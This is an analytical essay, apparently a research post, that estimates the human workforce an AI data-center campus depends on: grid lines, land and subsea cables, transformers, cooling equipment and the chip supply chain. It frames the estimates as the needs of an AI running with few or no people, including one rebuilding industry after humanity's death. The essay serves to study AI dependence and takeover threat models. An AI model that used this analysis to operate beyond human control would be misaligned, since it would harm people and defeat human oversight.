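The share would mean little if the campus were the last customer. The campus would need only the lines it used, but it would have to maintain all of those. If its power plant were 200 kilometers away and it had two separate lines for safety, it would have 400 kilometers of line to maintain. That takes about 12 field workers, plus ten people to fill two control-room positions.

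Building the plant next to the data center removes nearly all of this work. The remaining lines are short enough to bury or inspect in a morning, and the electricians already counted in the plant and data center crews can do most of the upkeep. The campus still needs relay specialists, because a fault on a private grid can damage generators as badly as one on a public grid.

An isolated campus can't draw on the public grid's shared reserves, thousands of megawatts that cover the sudden loss of a generator. If the campus runs on two large gas turbines, one failure removes about half its power. Unless it has standby turbines or batteries, and people to maintain them, it then has to cut its computing within seconds.

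Computers can realistically cut their demand for power, at least with some warning. On the June evening that Billo describes, cryptocurrency miners in Texas had reduced their use from 1,800 megawatts to 400 because prices were high. An AI could do the same by pausing training runs.

A gas-fired campus also depends on the grid indirectly, because its fuel supply needs grid power, as the Texas freeze showed. Solar panels and batteries make a campus more independent of the grid.

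### Fiber on land

A data cable on land contains hair-thin glass fibers that carry pulses of light. It usually runs underground along a road or railway, or hangs from utility poles. The light fades with distance, so long routes need amplifiers about every 80 kilometers, in huts with batteries and often a generator. Even a campus with its own power plant can lose its outside data links when the public grid fails and the huts run out of backup power.

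The United States had 97,760 telecommunications line workers in 2025, according to America by Numbers' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers vs Telecommunications Line Installers and Repairers*. This is the closest available figure for fiber technicians, but it includes people who install copper and television cable. Most of the work is connecting homes and businesses, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people maintain long-distance routes.

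Excavators are a leading cause of damage to fiber-optic cables. A 1990s rule of thumb is about two cuts a year per 1,000 kilometers of long-distance cable. To find a break, technicians send a light pulse down the fiber and time its reflection. They then dig up the cable, insert a new length and melt the glass ends together. The repair usually takes no more than a day.

With two separate 500-kilometer routes, the reference campus could expect about two cable cuts a year. A crew of four could repair both in a few days of work, and the other route would carry the traffic during each repair. The crew has to be on call all year for those few days, so it makes sense for many customers to share one.

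### Two hundred repairs a year at sea

Subsea cables carry nearly all data between continents. Repair ships fix 190 to 200 faults a year, according to *Submarine Cable Repair and Maintenance Analysis in the Pacific Islands* (Constable, 2026). The number has stayed flat while the network has grown from 1 million to 1.5 million kilometers, according to *Lessons From SubOptic 2025* (2025), a blog's notes on a talk by Meta. Nearly half of the faults are electrical leaks in the cable's insulation. These don't always interrupt the data, and repairs can often wait.

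Meta attributes 86 percent of undersea cable faults to fishing gear and anchors. If fishing and shipping stopped, only about 28 faults a year would remain, from causes such as undersea landslides and wear against rocks. Having fewer faults would help an AI trying to manage with fewer people, although the AI would still depend on shipping for its own supplies.

Of the 62 cable ships worldwide, only 19 work full time under maintenance contracts, and 17 others switch between laying new cables and repairing old ones. The repair ships average 29 years old. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance*, an industry study (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025), gives an expected service life of about 40 years and projects that 15 of the ships will need replacing by 2040. Without new ships, the fleet could therefore keep operating on spares for perhaps a decade, with fewer ships each year.

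The repair ship *Léon Thévenin*, which serves most of sub-Saharan Africa, has a crew of nearly 60, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Down to the wire* (2023). Four of them spliced the cable, while the rest operated the ship, handled the cable and kept everyone fed. Constable and colleagues write that each repair ship needs two full crews, so that one can rest ashore. At 60 people per crew, the 19 full-time ships employ about 2,300 people, or 1.5 per 1,000 kilometers of cable. Power lines need about nine times as many line workers per kilometer as cables need ship crew.

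An undersea cable repair begins when a network control center notices the fault and calls the maintenance company. A ship's crew loads spare cable, sails to the site, and finds the damaged cable by dragging a hook along the seabed or using an underwater robot. The crew lifts one end to the surface, then the other, and splices in a new section. Joining the fibers can take up to 48 hours, according to Slashdot's *Africa's Only Internet Cable Repair Ship Keeps the Continent Online*.

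| Stage | Typical time | Where the figure applies |
|---|---|---|
| From the call to departure | 23 days | World average |
| Voyage | 7–8 days | World average |
| Work on site | 12–16 days | Deep water in the Pacific |

These stages add up to about 45 days, but many urgent repairs take less time. Panayamadam (2026) gives an average of 15 days in the North Atlantic and 30 or more in the Asia-Pacific region. The figure for the wait before departure also includes faults that the owners chose to leave for later. A ship can normally be ready within 24 hours, and the main causes of delay are permits and waiting for a free ship. One repair took 947 days, entirely because of regulation. An AI with its own ship and no permits to wait for could restore a deep-water cable in a little over three weeks.

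The SAT-3 cable off West Africa was expected to be repaired about four weeks after it failed, which falls between these estimates. It failed on March 14, 2024, in a suspected undersea landslide that damaged four cables. The repair ship *Léon Thévenin* sailed on March 19, reached the site at the end of the month, and was due to finish by the second week of April, according to Data Center Dynamics' *First cable repair ship arrives at SAT-3 site in West Africa*.

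Large events create queues for cable repairs. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, seven of the country's 12 transpacific cables broke, and one ship worked for 154 days straight to repair many of them (Newser's *The Internet as We Know It Depends on 22 Ships*).

The number of ships, like the number of line crews, depends heavily on distance. One ship based in Fiji maintains more than 100,000 kilometers of cable across about 60 percent of the Pacific. The region averages only three repairs a year, which take about a fifth of the ship's time. In Southeast Asia, where more than half of the world's repairs are made, ships are often busy 80 to 90 percent of the time. If faults fell to 28 a year, two or three ships could make all the repairs, but each ocean would still need a ship within reach.

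### One campus, one continent or the whole world

An AI that runs on a single campus can keep computing without long-distance cables, because its chips communicate over fiber inside the buildings. It needs an outside link only to send instructions, receive information, or let remote staff and software control equipment elsewhere. The most important of these links may be to the gas pipeline's control room.

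A satellite connection could handle much of this. By Constable's figures, satellite capacity costs about 2,800 times as much per megabyte as subsea cable capacity. That makes it too expensive for bulk traffic, but matters little for text and commands. A satellite connection could also carry a copy of the AI. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. A single pair of modern subsea fibers could carry it in less than a second. But satellites also wear out, usually after five to ten years in low orbit, and replacing them requires a rocket industry.

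Several campuses on one continent need land fiber to work closely together. Training one model across distant sites requires exchanging large amounts of data repeatedly, so a cut fiber would stop or slow the run. Campuses that each run their own copies of a finished model can work separately for weeks and exchange only small messages.

An AI with campuses on three continents would likewise lose speed and coordination if every subsea cable failed, but each campus would keep running as long as it had local power, cooling and staff. The AI would lose much more if it relied on those cables to direct factories and suppliers abroad. Subsea links can also fail on land. After an earthquake in Vanuatu in 2024, the subsea cable was intact, but a fire in the station where it came ashore cut off nearly all telecommunications for ten days.

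### Lines and cables for the reference campus

The low figures for a connected campus come from its share of a lean transmission grid, 1,000 kilometers of line. The high figures for line workers, technicians and dispatchers are all US jobs in those occupations divided by the country's average power output of 506 gigawatts. They are almost certainly too high because they include people who maintain wires to homes. The high figure for tree crews is based on fast-growing forest.

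| Work | Connected, low | Connected, high | Isolated, low | Isolated, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line workers | 10 | 250 | 0 | 5 |
| Substation and relay technicians | 10 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Tree crews | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Control room | 10 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Data links on land | 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 350 | 5 | 25 |

The low figure for data links covers one splicing crew and an amplifier technician. The high figure adds a second crew, more technicians and a monitoring position. For an isolated campus, the high figures include a position to balance the private grid and a few people to maintain a satellite link or a short fiber route.

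A cable to another continent adds 15 to 140 people. The low figure is a 10,000-kilometer cable's share of the world's repair crews. The high figure is for a campus that can't share a ship and so needs two crews of 60, plus about 20 people for the landing stations and the store of spare cable. None of these numbers include the factory workers who make new transformers, cables and ships.

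## How many people make transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment?

Replacing the reference campus's worn-out transformers, switchgear and cooling machines takes the yearly work of roughly 50 to 90 people. About three-quarters of that work goes into cooling equipment. But these people work in factories with several hundred employees each, and the campus would need those factories even if it were their only customer.

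### Building a large transformer

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. It has copper coils around a steel core. Current in one coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in another coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages. A large power transformer handles at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 100 megawatts. The biggest weigh about 400 tons, according to Pereira's (2026) Department of Energy presentation, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*.

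The core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystals are aligned so that it magnetizes easily in one direction. An insulating coating on each sheet reduces stray currents that would heat the core. Automatic machines now usually cut the sheets, according to *E-Stacker*, a page by the manufacturer Virginia Transformer. Workers or machines then stack them with interlocking corners.

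Winders wrap insulated copper around a cylinder on a lathe. A high-voltage coil is a stack of flat discs, and the copper has to pass from one disc to the next without a break. To keep it continuous, the winder lays some discs from the inside out and then turns them over by hand, according to Virginia Transformer's *Winding*.

A crew fits the coils onto the core and puts the assembly in an oven, where hot vapor and a vacuum draw the moisture out of the paper insulation. One Virginia Transformer plant in Georgia has three of these ovens, each larger than 13,000 cubic feet. The crew then seals the assembly in a steel tank and fills the tank with oil, which insulates the coils and carries off heat. Testing is the last step, according to Prolec GE Waukesha (2024), another manufacturer. Testers measure energy losses and apply voltage surges that imitate lightning. A mistake in a coil may not show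 up until then, and fixing it means taking the transformer apart.

### Why people still wind coils

Factories make only about 1.3 large transformers per design, by Pereira's figures, so a robot programmed for one coil would rarely repeat it. Automation works better where orders are more alike. A factory in Athens, Georgia, where customers chose from the options in an online product configurator, halved its labor costs by automating winding and tank-making, according to ABB Review (2001).

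Winding large coils has also become less manual. Virginia Transformer has machines that count the turns, keep the copper under tension and make the difficult bends where conductors swap places. On its horizontal machines, the winder only has to tape the conductor. The company says the work still needs extremely skilled and experienced winders.

How long it takes to train a coil winder is uncertain. Most US makers of large transformers needed more than 90 days to find and train new employees, according to *The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (2021), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Ninety days is probably enough for simple tasks. But if a large coil takes two or three weeks, a trainee works on only about 20 a year, so one to three years seems more realistic before a winder can be trusted to work alone.

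### Workers per transformer

Manufacturers rarely publish both how many people they employ and how many large transformers they make, so we have to work out the labor per transformer from expansion plans and sales.

In May 2025, the Korean company Hyosung planned to nearly double output at its Memphis transformer plant to over 250 units a year (Surrett, 2025, *South Korean company to double capacity at South Memphis facility*). The expansion would create more than 120 jobs (Expansion Solutions Magazine, *South Korean power transformer manufacturer to invest $51 million in Memphis*). Six months later, Hyosung announced another 240 jobs and a further 50 percent increase in capacity (State of Tennessee, 2025, *Hyosung HICO, Ltd. Expands U.S. Manufacturing Headquarters for Second Time*).

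HD Hyundai's plant in Alabama has about 460 employees and $400 million in revenue, Construction Equipment Guide reports. The number of transformers the plant sells for that revenue depends on their price. US factories sold 137 large transformers for $234 million in 2019, or $1.7 million each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Power Magazine reports that prices have since risen by 77 percent, to about $3 million.

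Two more estimates are based on the bureau's survey. US transformer makers had $290,000 in sales per production worker in 2019, and labor made up 36 percent of costs on average. The last row of the table assumes that a worker costs $80,000 a year.

| Basis | Worker-years per large transformer |
|---|---|
| Hyosung, first expansion: 120 jobs for about 120 more units a year | 1 |
| Hyosung, second expansion: 240 jobs for about 125 more units a year | 2 |
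| HD Hyundai: 460 people for about 130 units a year | 3.5 |
| US industry, 2019: sales per production worker | 6 |
| US industry, 2019: labor's share of costs | 8 |

The Hyosung figures are probably too low because a plant that expands already has designers, testers and managers. Expansion plans also change. Virginia Transformer (2025) expected 400 new jobs in Georgia to raise production by about 70 percent, but Virginia Transformer (2026) put the production increase at 50 percent. The Hyundai figure could also be too low, since the plant makes extra-high-voltage units. If these sell for $6 million each, the labor per unit doubles to 7 worker-years. A range of 2 to 8 worker-years seems reasonable.

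### One replacement every few years

Suppose the campus and its grid connection have ten large transformers of 200 MVA each, enough to carry twice the campus's load. For its *Analysis of AC Transformer Reliability*, CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, surveyed 66 utilities. Over more than 425,000 transformer-years, they had 1,204 major failures and 1,916 retirements, or 0.28 and 0.45 percent a year. At those combined rates, the campus would replace one large transformer about every 14 years.

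That is probably too optimistic over the long run, because the risk that a failed unit has to be scrapped rises faster after age 20, and many of the transformers in the survey may be younger. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives an average life of 30 to 40 years. If transformers last 35 years on average, the campus needs a new one every three and a half years, and the labor averages 0.15 to 2.3 full-time workers.

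The campus also has about 500 small transformers, if each delivers 2 megawatts to racks and cooling machines. If they also last 35 years, about 14 wear out each year. Assuming each replacement takes 300 to 600 hours of factory work, building them takes two to five workers, which is more than the large transformers need.

### Switchgear

Switchgear connects and disconnects circuits. Its most demanding part is the circuit breaker, which must pull two contacts apart and put out the electric arc between them within a fraction of a second. In most high-voltage breakers, the contacts sit in a sealed chamber of insulating gas. Workers machine the contacts, assemble the chamber in a clean room, fill it, check it for leaks and test it at high voltage. The designs repeat far more often than those of large transformers, so factories can produce the equipment in series.

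CIGRE found that switchgear generally performs well, although some designs more than 35 years old fail far more often. If the campus has 30 high-voltage breakers and 1,500 cabinets of lower-voltage switchgear, and each lasts 35 years, it must replace about one breaker and 43 cabinets a year. Making these would take three to five people, at 400 hours per breaker and 100 to 200 hours per cabinet. The hours and quantities are rough assumptions, but even if the work were three times as much, it would take at most 15 people.

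### Chillers, pumps and coolant distribution units

Cooling machines wear out faster because they have moving parts that run day and night. A chiller consists of a compressor, two heat exchangers, a motor and controls. Factory workers fit copper tubes into the heat exchangers, weld and braze the joints, check for leaks, add refrigerant and run the machine under load. A coolant distribution unit is a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger keeps the liquid that flows through the racks separate from the building's water loop. The unit is simpler to build than a chiller, but its inside has to be very clean because the channels in the cold plates are narrow enough to clog.

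The reference campus has about 350 chillers and 470 coolant distribution units (the pumping units in its cooling crew's workload). The table also includes an assumed 300 separate large pumps.

| Machine | Number | Assumed life | Replaced per year | Assumed hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chillers | 350 | 20 years | 17–18 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Coolant distribution units | 470 | 12 years | 39 | 300–600 |
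| Large pumps | 300 | 15 years | 20 | 50 |

The work takes 30,000 to 59,000 hours a year, or 17 to 34 full-time workers. Unlike the transformer estimate, this one isn't based on factory records. The life of coolant distribution units is especially uncertain because few have run at this scale for 12 years.

### Fifty tons of steel

The campus needs only about 50 tons of electrical steel a year, assuming 80 tons in the core of a large transformer and 2 tons in a small one. The United States imported an estimated 68,000 metric tons in 2019 just as cores and their cut sheets, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Only one US company made the steel at the time, and its chief executive had said that the two sites producing it were unprofitable and might close.

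A mill can't supply 50 tons with a thousandth of its crew, because it still has to melt, roll, anneal and coat the steel in long, carefully controlled steps. Transformer factories can't cut their crews in proportion to output either. In 2010 Waukesha Electric planned a plant to make about 50 large transformers a year (Electricity Forum's *Waukesha plans $70 million expansion*), which would be enough for 175 campuses even if each needed a replacement every three and a half years. Factories that make small transformers can't easily switch to large ones, because they usually lack the heavy cranes and other equipment needed.

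A factory that served one campus would also have trouble keeping its specialists in practice. Its winders could work on small transformers between large orders, but its high-voltage testers might go years without testing a large one.

### Four-year waits

In 2020 a buyer could get a transformer in months. By 2024 the wait was two to four years, and one US factory quoted five, according to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024). Power Magazine reports that the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for generator step-up units, which raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage. It also reports an estimated 30 percent shortfall in power transformer supply that year. In May 2026, pv magazine USA reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

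Demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation transformers rose by 116 percent. If replacement orders in 2025 were no higher than total demand in 2019, growth accounted for at least 73 percent of that year's orders for step-up units and at least 54 percent for substation units. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes the rise in demand for step-up units to new renewable power plants.

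The true shares could be higher, because some orders in 2019 were probably for growth too. At the failure and retirement rates in CIGRE's survey, the 750 units the country bought that year would be enough to maintain a fleet of about 100,000, or 80 per gigawatt of generating capacity, which is implausibly many. The Bureau of Industry and Security, however, describes demand for large units as mostly replacement and modernization.

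Replacing many old transformers at once would shift the shares the other way. Many reports give an average age of 38 to 40 years for large US transformers, which would mean many are due for retirement. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traced that figure to industry participants' estimates at a 2011 trade hearing, which were not based on data about individual transformers.

Steady replacement alone would probably not cause a shortage. In 2020 US makers of large transformers were using less than 40 percent of their capacity. S&P Global reports that manufacturers had cut capacity when demand was weak earlier, and they are now adding it back. Hitachi Energy plans to add 825 jobs in Virginia, where it has about 670 employees (Transformers Magazine (2026)), and about 500 near Montreal (Hitachi (2025)). A new Virginia Transformer plant in Alabama will employ 1,100 people at full production,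 according to Plant Service (2026). Together with the expansions by Hyosung, HD Hyundai and Virginia Transformer's Georgia plant, these plans add up to about 3,400 new jobs. An AI that only wanted to maintain its hardware could do without nearly all of them.

### Spares, repairs and lighter loads

Two spare large transformers would probably protect the campus for 20 years. At CIGRE's failure rate, ten transformers would average 0.57 major failures in that time, with about a 2 percent chance of more than two. If the failure rate were twice as high, that chance would be 11 percent. These estimates assume that failures are independent, but ten units of the same design could share a defect.

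When units are identical, any spare fits. Utilities can't count on that, and stakeholders told the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that the lack of standard designs would make a federal reserve of transformers harder to set up. Spares should also be on site, because moving several hundred tons takes special railcars or trailers and a crew that knows how to use them.

Refurbishment can extend a transformer's life further. Crews can filter and dry the oil and replace the bushings, the insulators that carry the conductors through the tank. A workshop can also rewind the coils around the old core, which hardly ages. Rewinding takes skilled winders, copper and paper, but no new electrical steel, so a campus that rewound its transformers might not need a steel mill for many decades.

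Running a transformer below its rating slows the aging of its paper insulation. At 80 percent of full load, the current produces 64 percent as much heat in the coils. By a common engineering rule, each 6°C drop halves the rate of aging, so if the hottest spot is 18°C cooler, the paper lasts eight times as long. The bushings and moving parts benefit much less.

Cooling equipment would run short first. A stock of spares equal to a fifth of the machines would cover four years of replacements for chillers but less than two and a half for coolant distribution units. Cutting the computing load by a fifth would free about as many machines as that stock holds. A new campus could go longer without replacements, since few chillers wear out in their first ten years and mechanics can keep old ones running with new compressors, motors and seals. With a good stock of parts, it seems possible to go 10 to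 20 years without new cooling machines, although stored seals and electronics also age.

### Equipment makers for the reference campus

The table compares the campus's share of the work with the staff of whole factories. It assumes that suppliers of steel, copper and parts need as many workers as the equipment factories do. The factory sizes are guesses, except those for the transformer plants.

| Work | Campus's share, low | Campus's share, high | Staff of whole factories |
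|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 3 | 7 | 460–1,100 |
| Switchgear | 3 | 5 | 300–600 |
| Cooling equipment | 17 | 34 | 300–800 |
| Suppliers | 23 | 46 | 1,000–1,500 for electrical steel alone |
| Total | 46 | 92 | about 2,000–4,000 |

A campus that had to support its own factories could get below 2,000 people by rewinding old transformers and building its chillers in a general machine shop, though each machine would take more labor. The campus would still need outside supplies of copper, insulating paper, refrigerant and bearings.

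## How many people does it take to replace worn-out chips and servers?

Replacing the reference campus's accelerators as they wear out takes the yearly work of roughly 200 to 3,000 people, depending mostly on how long the chips last. But chip production can't be scaled down to match one campus's demand, so the smallest complete chain of factories that could supply the campus would probably need 40,000 to 160,000 people, far more than all the layers described so far combined.

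### How long an accelerator lasts

An accelerator reaches the end of its life when it breaks or when newer chips make it not worth running. Published estimates of lifespan often mix the two. According to SpaceDaily, critics of the AI boom put the realistic lifespan at two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives one to three years.

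The short estimates of chip lifespan are mostly about obsolescence. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when a data center has a limited power supply, an old chip uses electricity that a newer one could turn into more computing. Nvidia's B100 reportedly draws twice as much power as the older A100 but does five times as much work (Goedecke, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*), so the A100 does 40 percent as much work per watt. That difference matters to a company competing for customers, but a campus that only has to hold its capacity constant can run old chips until they break.

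Goedecke traced the popular claim that the chips physically last "three years at most" to an anonymous Google architect, quoted on social media by an anonymous investor. There is better evidence that they last longer. Google has said it runs eight-year-old chips at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, though both companies have a financial interest in showing that chips last. Accounting lifetimes are also weak evidence, because a company can change them without changing its machines. Amazon, for example, extended its servers' depreciation period from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

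The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a US government supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran for nearly seven years. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues found that the GPUs' reliability depended on how well they shed heat. Goedecke looked at the best-cooled third of the machine. After six years, more than 90 percent of the GPUs in its coolest positions had survived, compared with a little over 60 percent in its warmest. The annual losses were about 2 percent in the coolest positions and 8 percent in the warmest. Titan's operators also had to rework the GPUs three times, twice because of the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards.

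Titan's rates are close to those used earlier for the campus's repairs, which were 3 percent a year from Microsoft's servers and 9 percent from Meta's training run. Newer chips may fail more often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the A100. But a memory error doesn't necessarily mean the chip has failed, and *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) found memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, based on two and a half years of errors on a large research system.

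If failure rates stayed constant with age, chips failing at 9 percent a year would last 11 years on average, and chips failing at 3 percent would last 33. But old chips probably fail more often, and no one has run modern accelerators at full load for 15 years. An average of 15 years is therefore optimistic, but possible for chips that stay cool.

| Average life | What it assumes | Accelerators replaced per year | Trays of four |
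|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Replacement as soon as better chips arrive | 110,000 | 27,500 |
| 6 years | The top of Nvidia's range | 55,000 | 13,750 |
| 15 years | Cool-running chips, used until they break | 22,000 | 5,500 |

Spare chips can postpone the need for new ones. *Characterizing GPU Resilience* estimates that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. Twenty percent of the campus's accelerators is 66,000 chips, enough to cover nearly seven years of failures at 3 percent a year, or about two years at 9 percent. Chips salvaged from other data centers would extend that time.

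### How a factory chain makes one accelerator

Designers at a company such as Nvidia describe the chip's circuits in code, and software turns the code into a layout. Testing a new design takes years of engineering. A campus that kept making the same chip could skip nearly all of this and reuse the existing masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns. A small shop could replace damaged masks.

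The physical work starts when a supplier melts very pure silicon, slowly pulls out a single large crystal, saws it into wafers 300 millimeters across, and polishes them. At the fab, machines build the circuits layer by layer. One machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, and reactive gases etch the pattern into the film. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, turning a blank wafer into finished chips involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months.

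The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. A laser produces the light by hitting tens of thousands of molten tin droplets every second, and extremely smooth mirrors focus it.

Another company's fab makes the memory. Each accelerator of the kind used at Abilene has eight stacks of at least eight memory chips each. A packaging plant mounts the stacks beside two large processor chips on a shared layer of wiring. Testers check the chips before and after packaging, because one bad part can ruin an expensive assembly. Workers at a server factory then fit four accelerators into a tray with ordinary processors, network chips and cold plates. They slide the trays into a rack, connect thousands of cables, and run the whole rack under load.

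### Who employs the workers today

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI processors, is the easiest to assess. These processors brought in a "high-teens percent" of its revenue in 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If the share of staff working on AI chips matches the share of revenue, that is about 18 percent of its 90,557 employees, or 16,000 people.

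High-performance computing, a broader category that also includes processors for ordinary computers, made up 58 percent of revenue in 2025. Its share had reached 68 percent by the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026). That figure can't be used as the AI share, but the increase suggests that more than 16,000 people now work on AI chips.

The table adds ASML and two companies further along the chain: SK Hynix, a leading maker of AI memory, and Foxconn, which assembles many AI servers. The headcounts for those two are rounded down to be safe. All the AI shares except TSMC's are guesses.

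| Step | Company | Employees | Share serving AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and packaging | TSMC | 90,557 | 18% | 16,000 |
| Lithography machines | ASML | over 44,000 | 15–25% | 7,000–11,000 |
| Memory | SK Hynix | over 30,000 | 30–50% | 9,000–15,000 |
| Server assembly | Foxconn | over 500,000 | 5–10% | 25,000–50,000 |

These four companies alone have roughly 57,000 to 92,000 people working on AI hardware. Many of them are there because the industry is growing. Zheng reports that TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, and an AI that was only replacing its worn-out chips wouldn't need those.

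### What people do in an automated fab

Automatic carriers move wafers between machines in a modern fab, and software decides which batch each machine processes next. An engineer who builds AI models for a US chip fab says the most advanced fabs are already fully automated, except for equipment maintenance and repair. TSMC still employed 24,917 technicians and 44,690 professionals, mostly engineers, at the end of 2025.

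The technicians clean deposits out of the machines, replace worn pumps and seals, and run test wafers before a machine goes back into production. Facility crews maintain the ultrapure water, toxic gas and air filter systems. Process engineers try to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. If a defect appears at step 350, the cause may be a small change at step 50, and to find it the engineers may have to compare data from many machines and then run more wafers to test their explanation.

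An AI could take over much of that analysis. If it did all the work of TSMC's managers, professionals and assistants, only the technicians would remain, about 28 percent of the staff. The actual reduction in staff would be smaller, because some engineers also work hands-on with the machines. But many of TSMC's engineers develop future generations of chips, and a campus that needed only today's chips could do without them even if no AI replaced them.

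### ASML's engineers and 5,100 suppliers

ASML makes chipmaking machines rather than chips, and about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A campus with a working fab might therefore seem able to do without ASML for decades.

One of ASML's oldest product lines shows why it couldn't. The PAS 5500 dates from the early 1990s, and ASML plans to keep these machines running until at least 2035. Its engineers have had to redesign obsolete electronics, reverse engineer old parts and recover lost documentation. Suppliers have stopped supporting some components, and experienced engineers are retiring. EUV machines are far more complicated, and some of their parts, such as the mirror closest to the exploding tin, wear out much sooner than the machine itself.

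Many of those parts come from outside ASML, which has 5,100 suppliers. Carl Zeiss SMT, for example, works with ASML on the optics. Most suppliers probably provide things that other companies could make. But if 1,000 of them make parts that are hard to replace, and each needs 5 to 30 people for that work, they add 5,000 to 30,000 people. ASML might need another 5,000 to 20,000 to service its machines and build a few new ones, not counting sales staff and most researchers.

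The fab also needs a steady flow of materials. TSMC lists five major suppliers each for wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases, and polishing supplies. A fab could manage with one supplier of each, but every supplier has its own plant, equipment and suppliers.

### Two hours of TSMC's output

The reference campus needs 2,750 processor wafers a year if each wafer yields enough good chips for 20 accelerators and each accelerator lasts six years. TSMC's four main fabs can process more than 13 million wafers a year, so the campus's yearly supply equals less than two hours of their normal output. If each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures, one EUV machine running at its rated 220 wafers an hour could finish the year's exposures in eight days.

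Memory takes more wafers. At 64 memory chips per accelerator and 350 good chips per wafer, the campus needs about 10,000 a year.

The campus accounts for a correspondingly small share of the work. TSMC had $122 billion in revenue in 2025, or about $1.35 million per employee. If it earns $2,000 for making and packaging each accelerator, 55,000 accelerators bring in $110 million, which corresponds to the work of about 80 people. Making the memory might take 50 to 150 people. If each rack takes 300 to 600 hours of labor, assembling 764 racks takes 130 to 260 people.

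These steps take 260 to 490 people in total. Suppliers of machines, materials and other parts might add one to two times that number, bringing the total to roughly 500 to 1,500.

But no one can build a fab that runs with only 80 people. TSMC says it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, so the same machines and engineers serve phones, cars and AI. Even if the campus were the only customer left, its fab would need at least one machine for every kind of step, and people who could repair each machine.

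dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post, argues that chip supply chains break when demand falls too far. By its figures, a fab becomes unsustainable below 50 to 60 percent of capacity, and a chemical company that loses its other customers closes the product line instead of shrinking it. This is an argument about profit, and an AI that controlled the factories could run them at 1 percent of capacity and accept the loss. It would still have to keep nearly full crews, though, just as it would at the mill that makes its transformer steel.

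The next table estimates the smallest complete chain for today's accelerators. The numbers are judgments, and the equipment rows are the most uncertain because no one has tried to make this equipment in tiny quantities.

| Part of the chain | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, software and testing | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Processor fab, masks and packaging | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Memory fab and stacking | 3,000 | 8,000 |
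| Lithography machines and their suppliers | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Other fab machines and their suppliers | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Wafers, chemicals and gases | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Circuit boards, connectors and server assembly | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 37,000 | 160,000 |

The total doesn't include miners or the makers of general goods such as steel and plastics. It would hardly change if the accelerators lasted 15 years instead of three, because these factories would have plenty of unused capacity either way. The same workforce could probably supply dozens of campuses before the fabs had to add many people.

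### Could an AI make chips in a simpler way?

Steven Byrnes thinks a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than today's, which companies have optimized for cost. His example is electron-beam lithography, in which a machine draws the pattern directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons instead of projecting it all at once. The machine can draw finer details than EUV and is vastly easier to build, but it is so slow that no company would use it for mass production. Byrnes suggests that an AI rebuilding industry after humanity's death could fill square kilometers of warehouse with millions of these machines.

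Writing one layer on a wafer with this method would take roughly 25 days. The writing time is the electric charge the coating needs divided by the beam's current. If the coating needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter and the pattern covers 30 percent of the wafer's 707 square centimeters, the total charge is 0.021 coulombs, which a beam of 10 nanoamperes delivers in 2.1 million seconds. The finest patterns may need a beam with a tenth of that current, which would take 250 days.

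An EUV machine can expose about 130,000 wafers in the 25 days an electron-beam writer takes to expose one, so replacing it would take about 130,000 writers. Byrnes's "millions" is therefore reasonable, or even low, for an industry of today's size. One campus would need about 6,000 writers with the stronger beam, or 60,000 with the weaker one, if they drew 15 layers on each processor wafer and 5 on each memory wafer. At 30 square meters each, they would fill 0.2 to 2 square kilometers.

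This might save labor. If each writer takes 2,000 hours to build, needs 100 hours of maintenance a year and lasts 20 years, maintaining and replacing the writers takes about 700 to 7,000 people. The total is 1,400 to 14,000 if their suppliers need the same number, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for ASML's machines and suppliers in the smallest chain.

So Byrnes is right that lithography could be simpler, and the number of machines isn't absurd for a single campus. But the fab would still need machines to deposit, etch, polish and inspect every layer, as well as pure silicon, special gases and stacked memory. Replacing EUV would cut the number of people by only about a quarter, to between 28,000 and 124,000. Similar shortcuts may exist for the other steps, but Byrnes didn't work them out.

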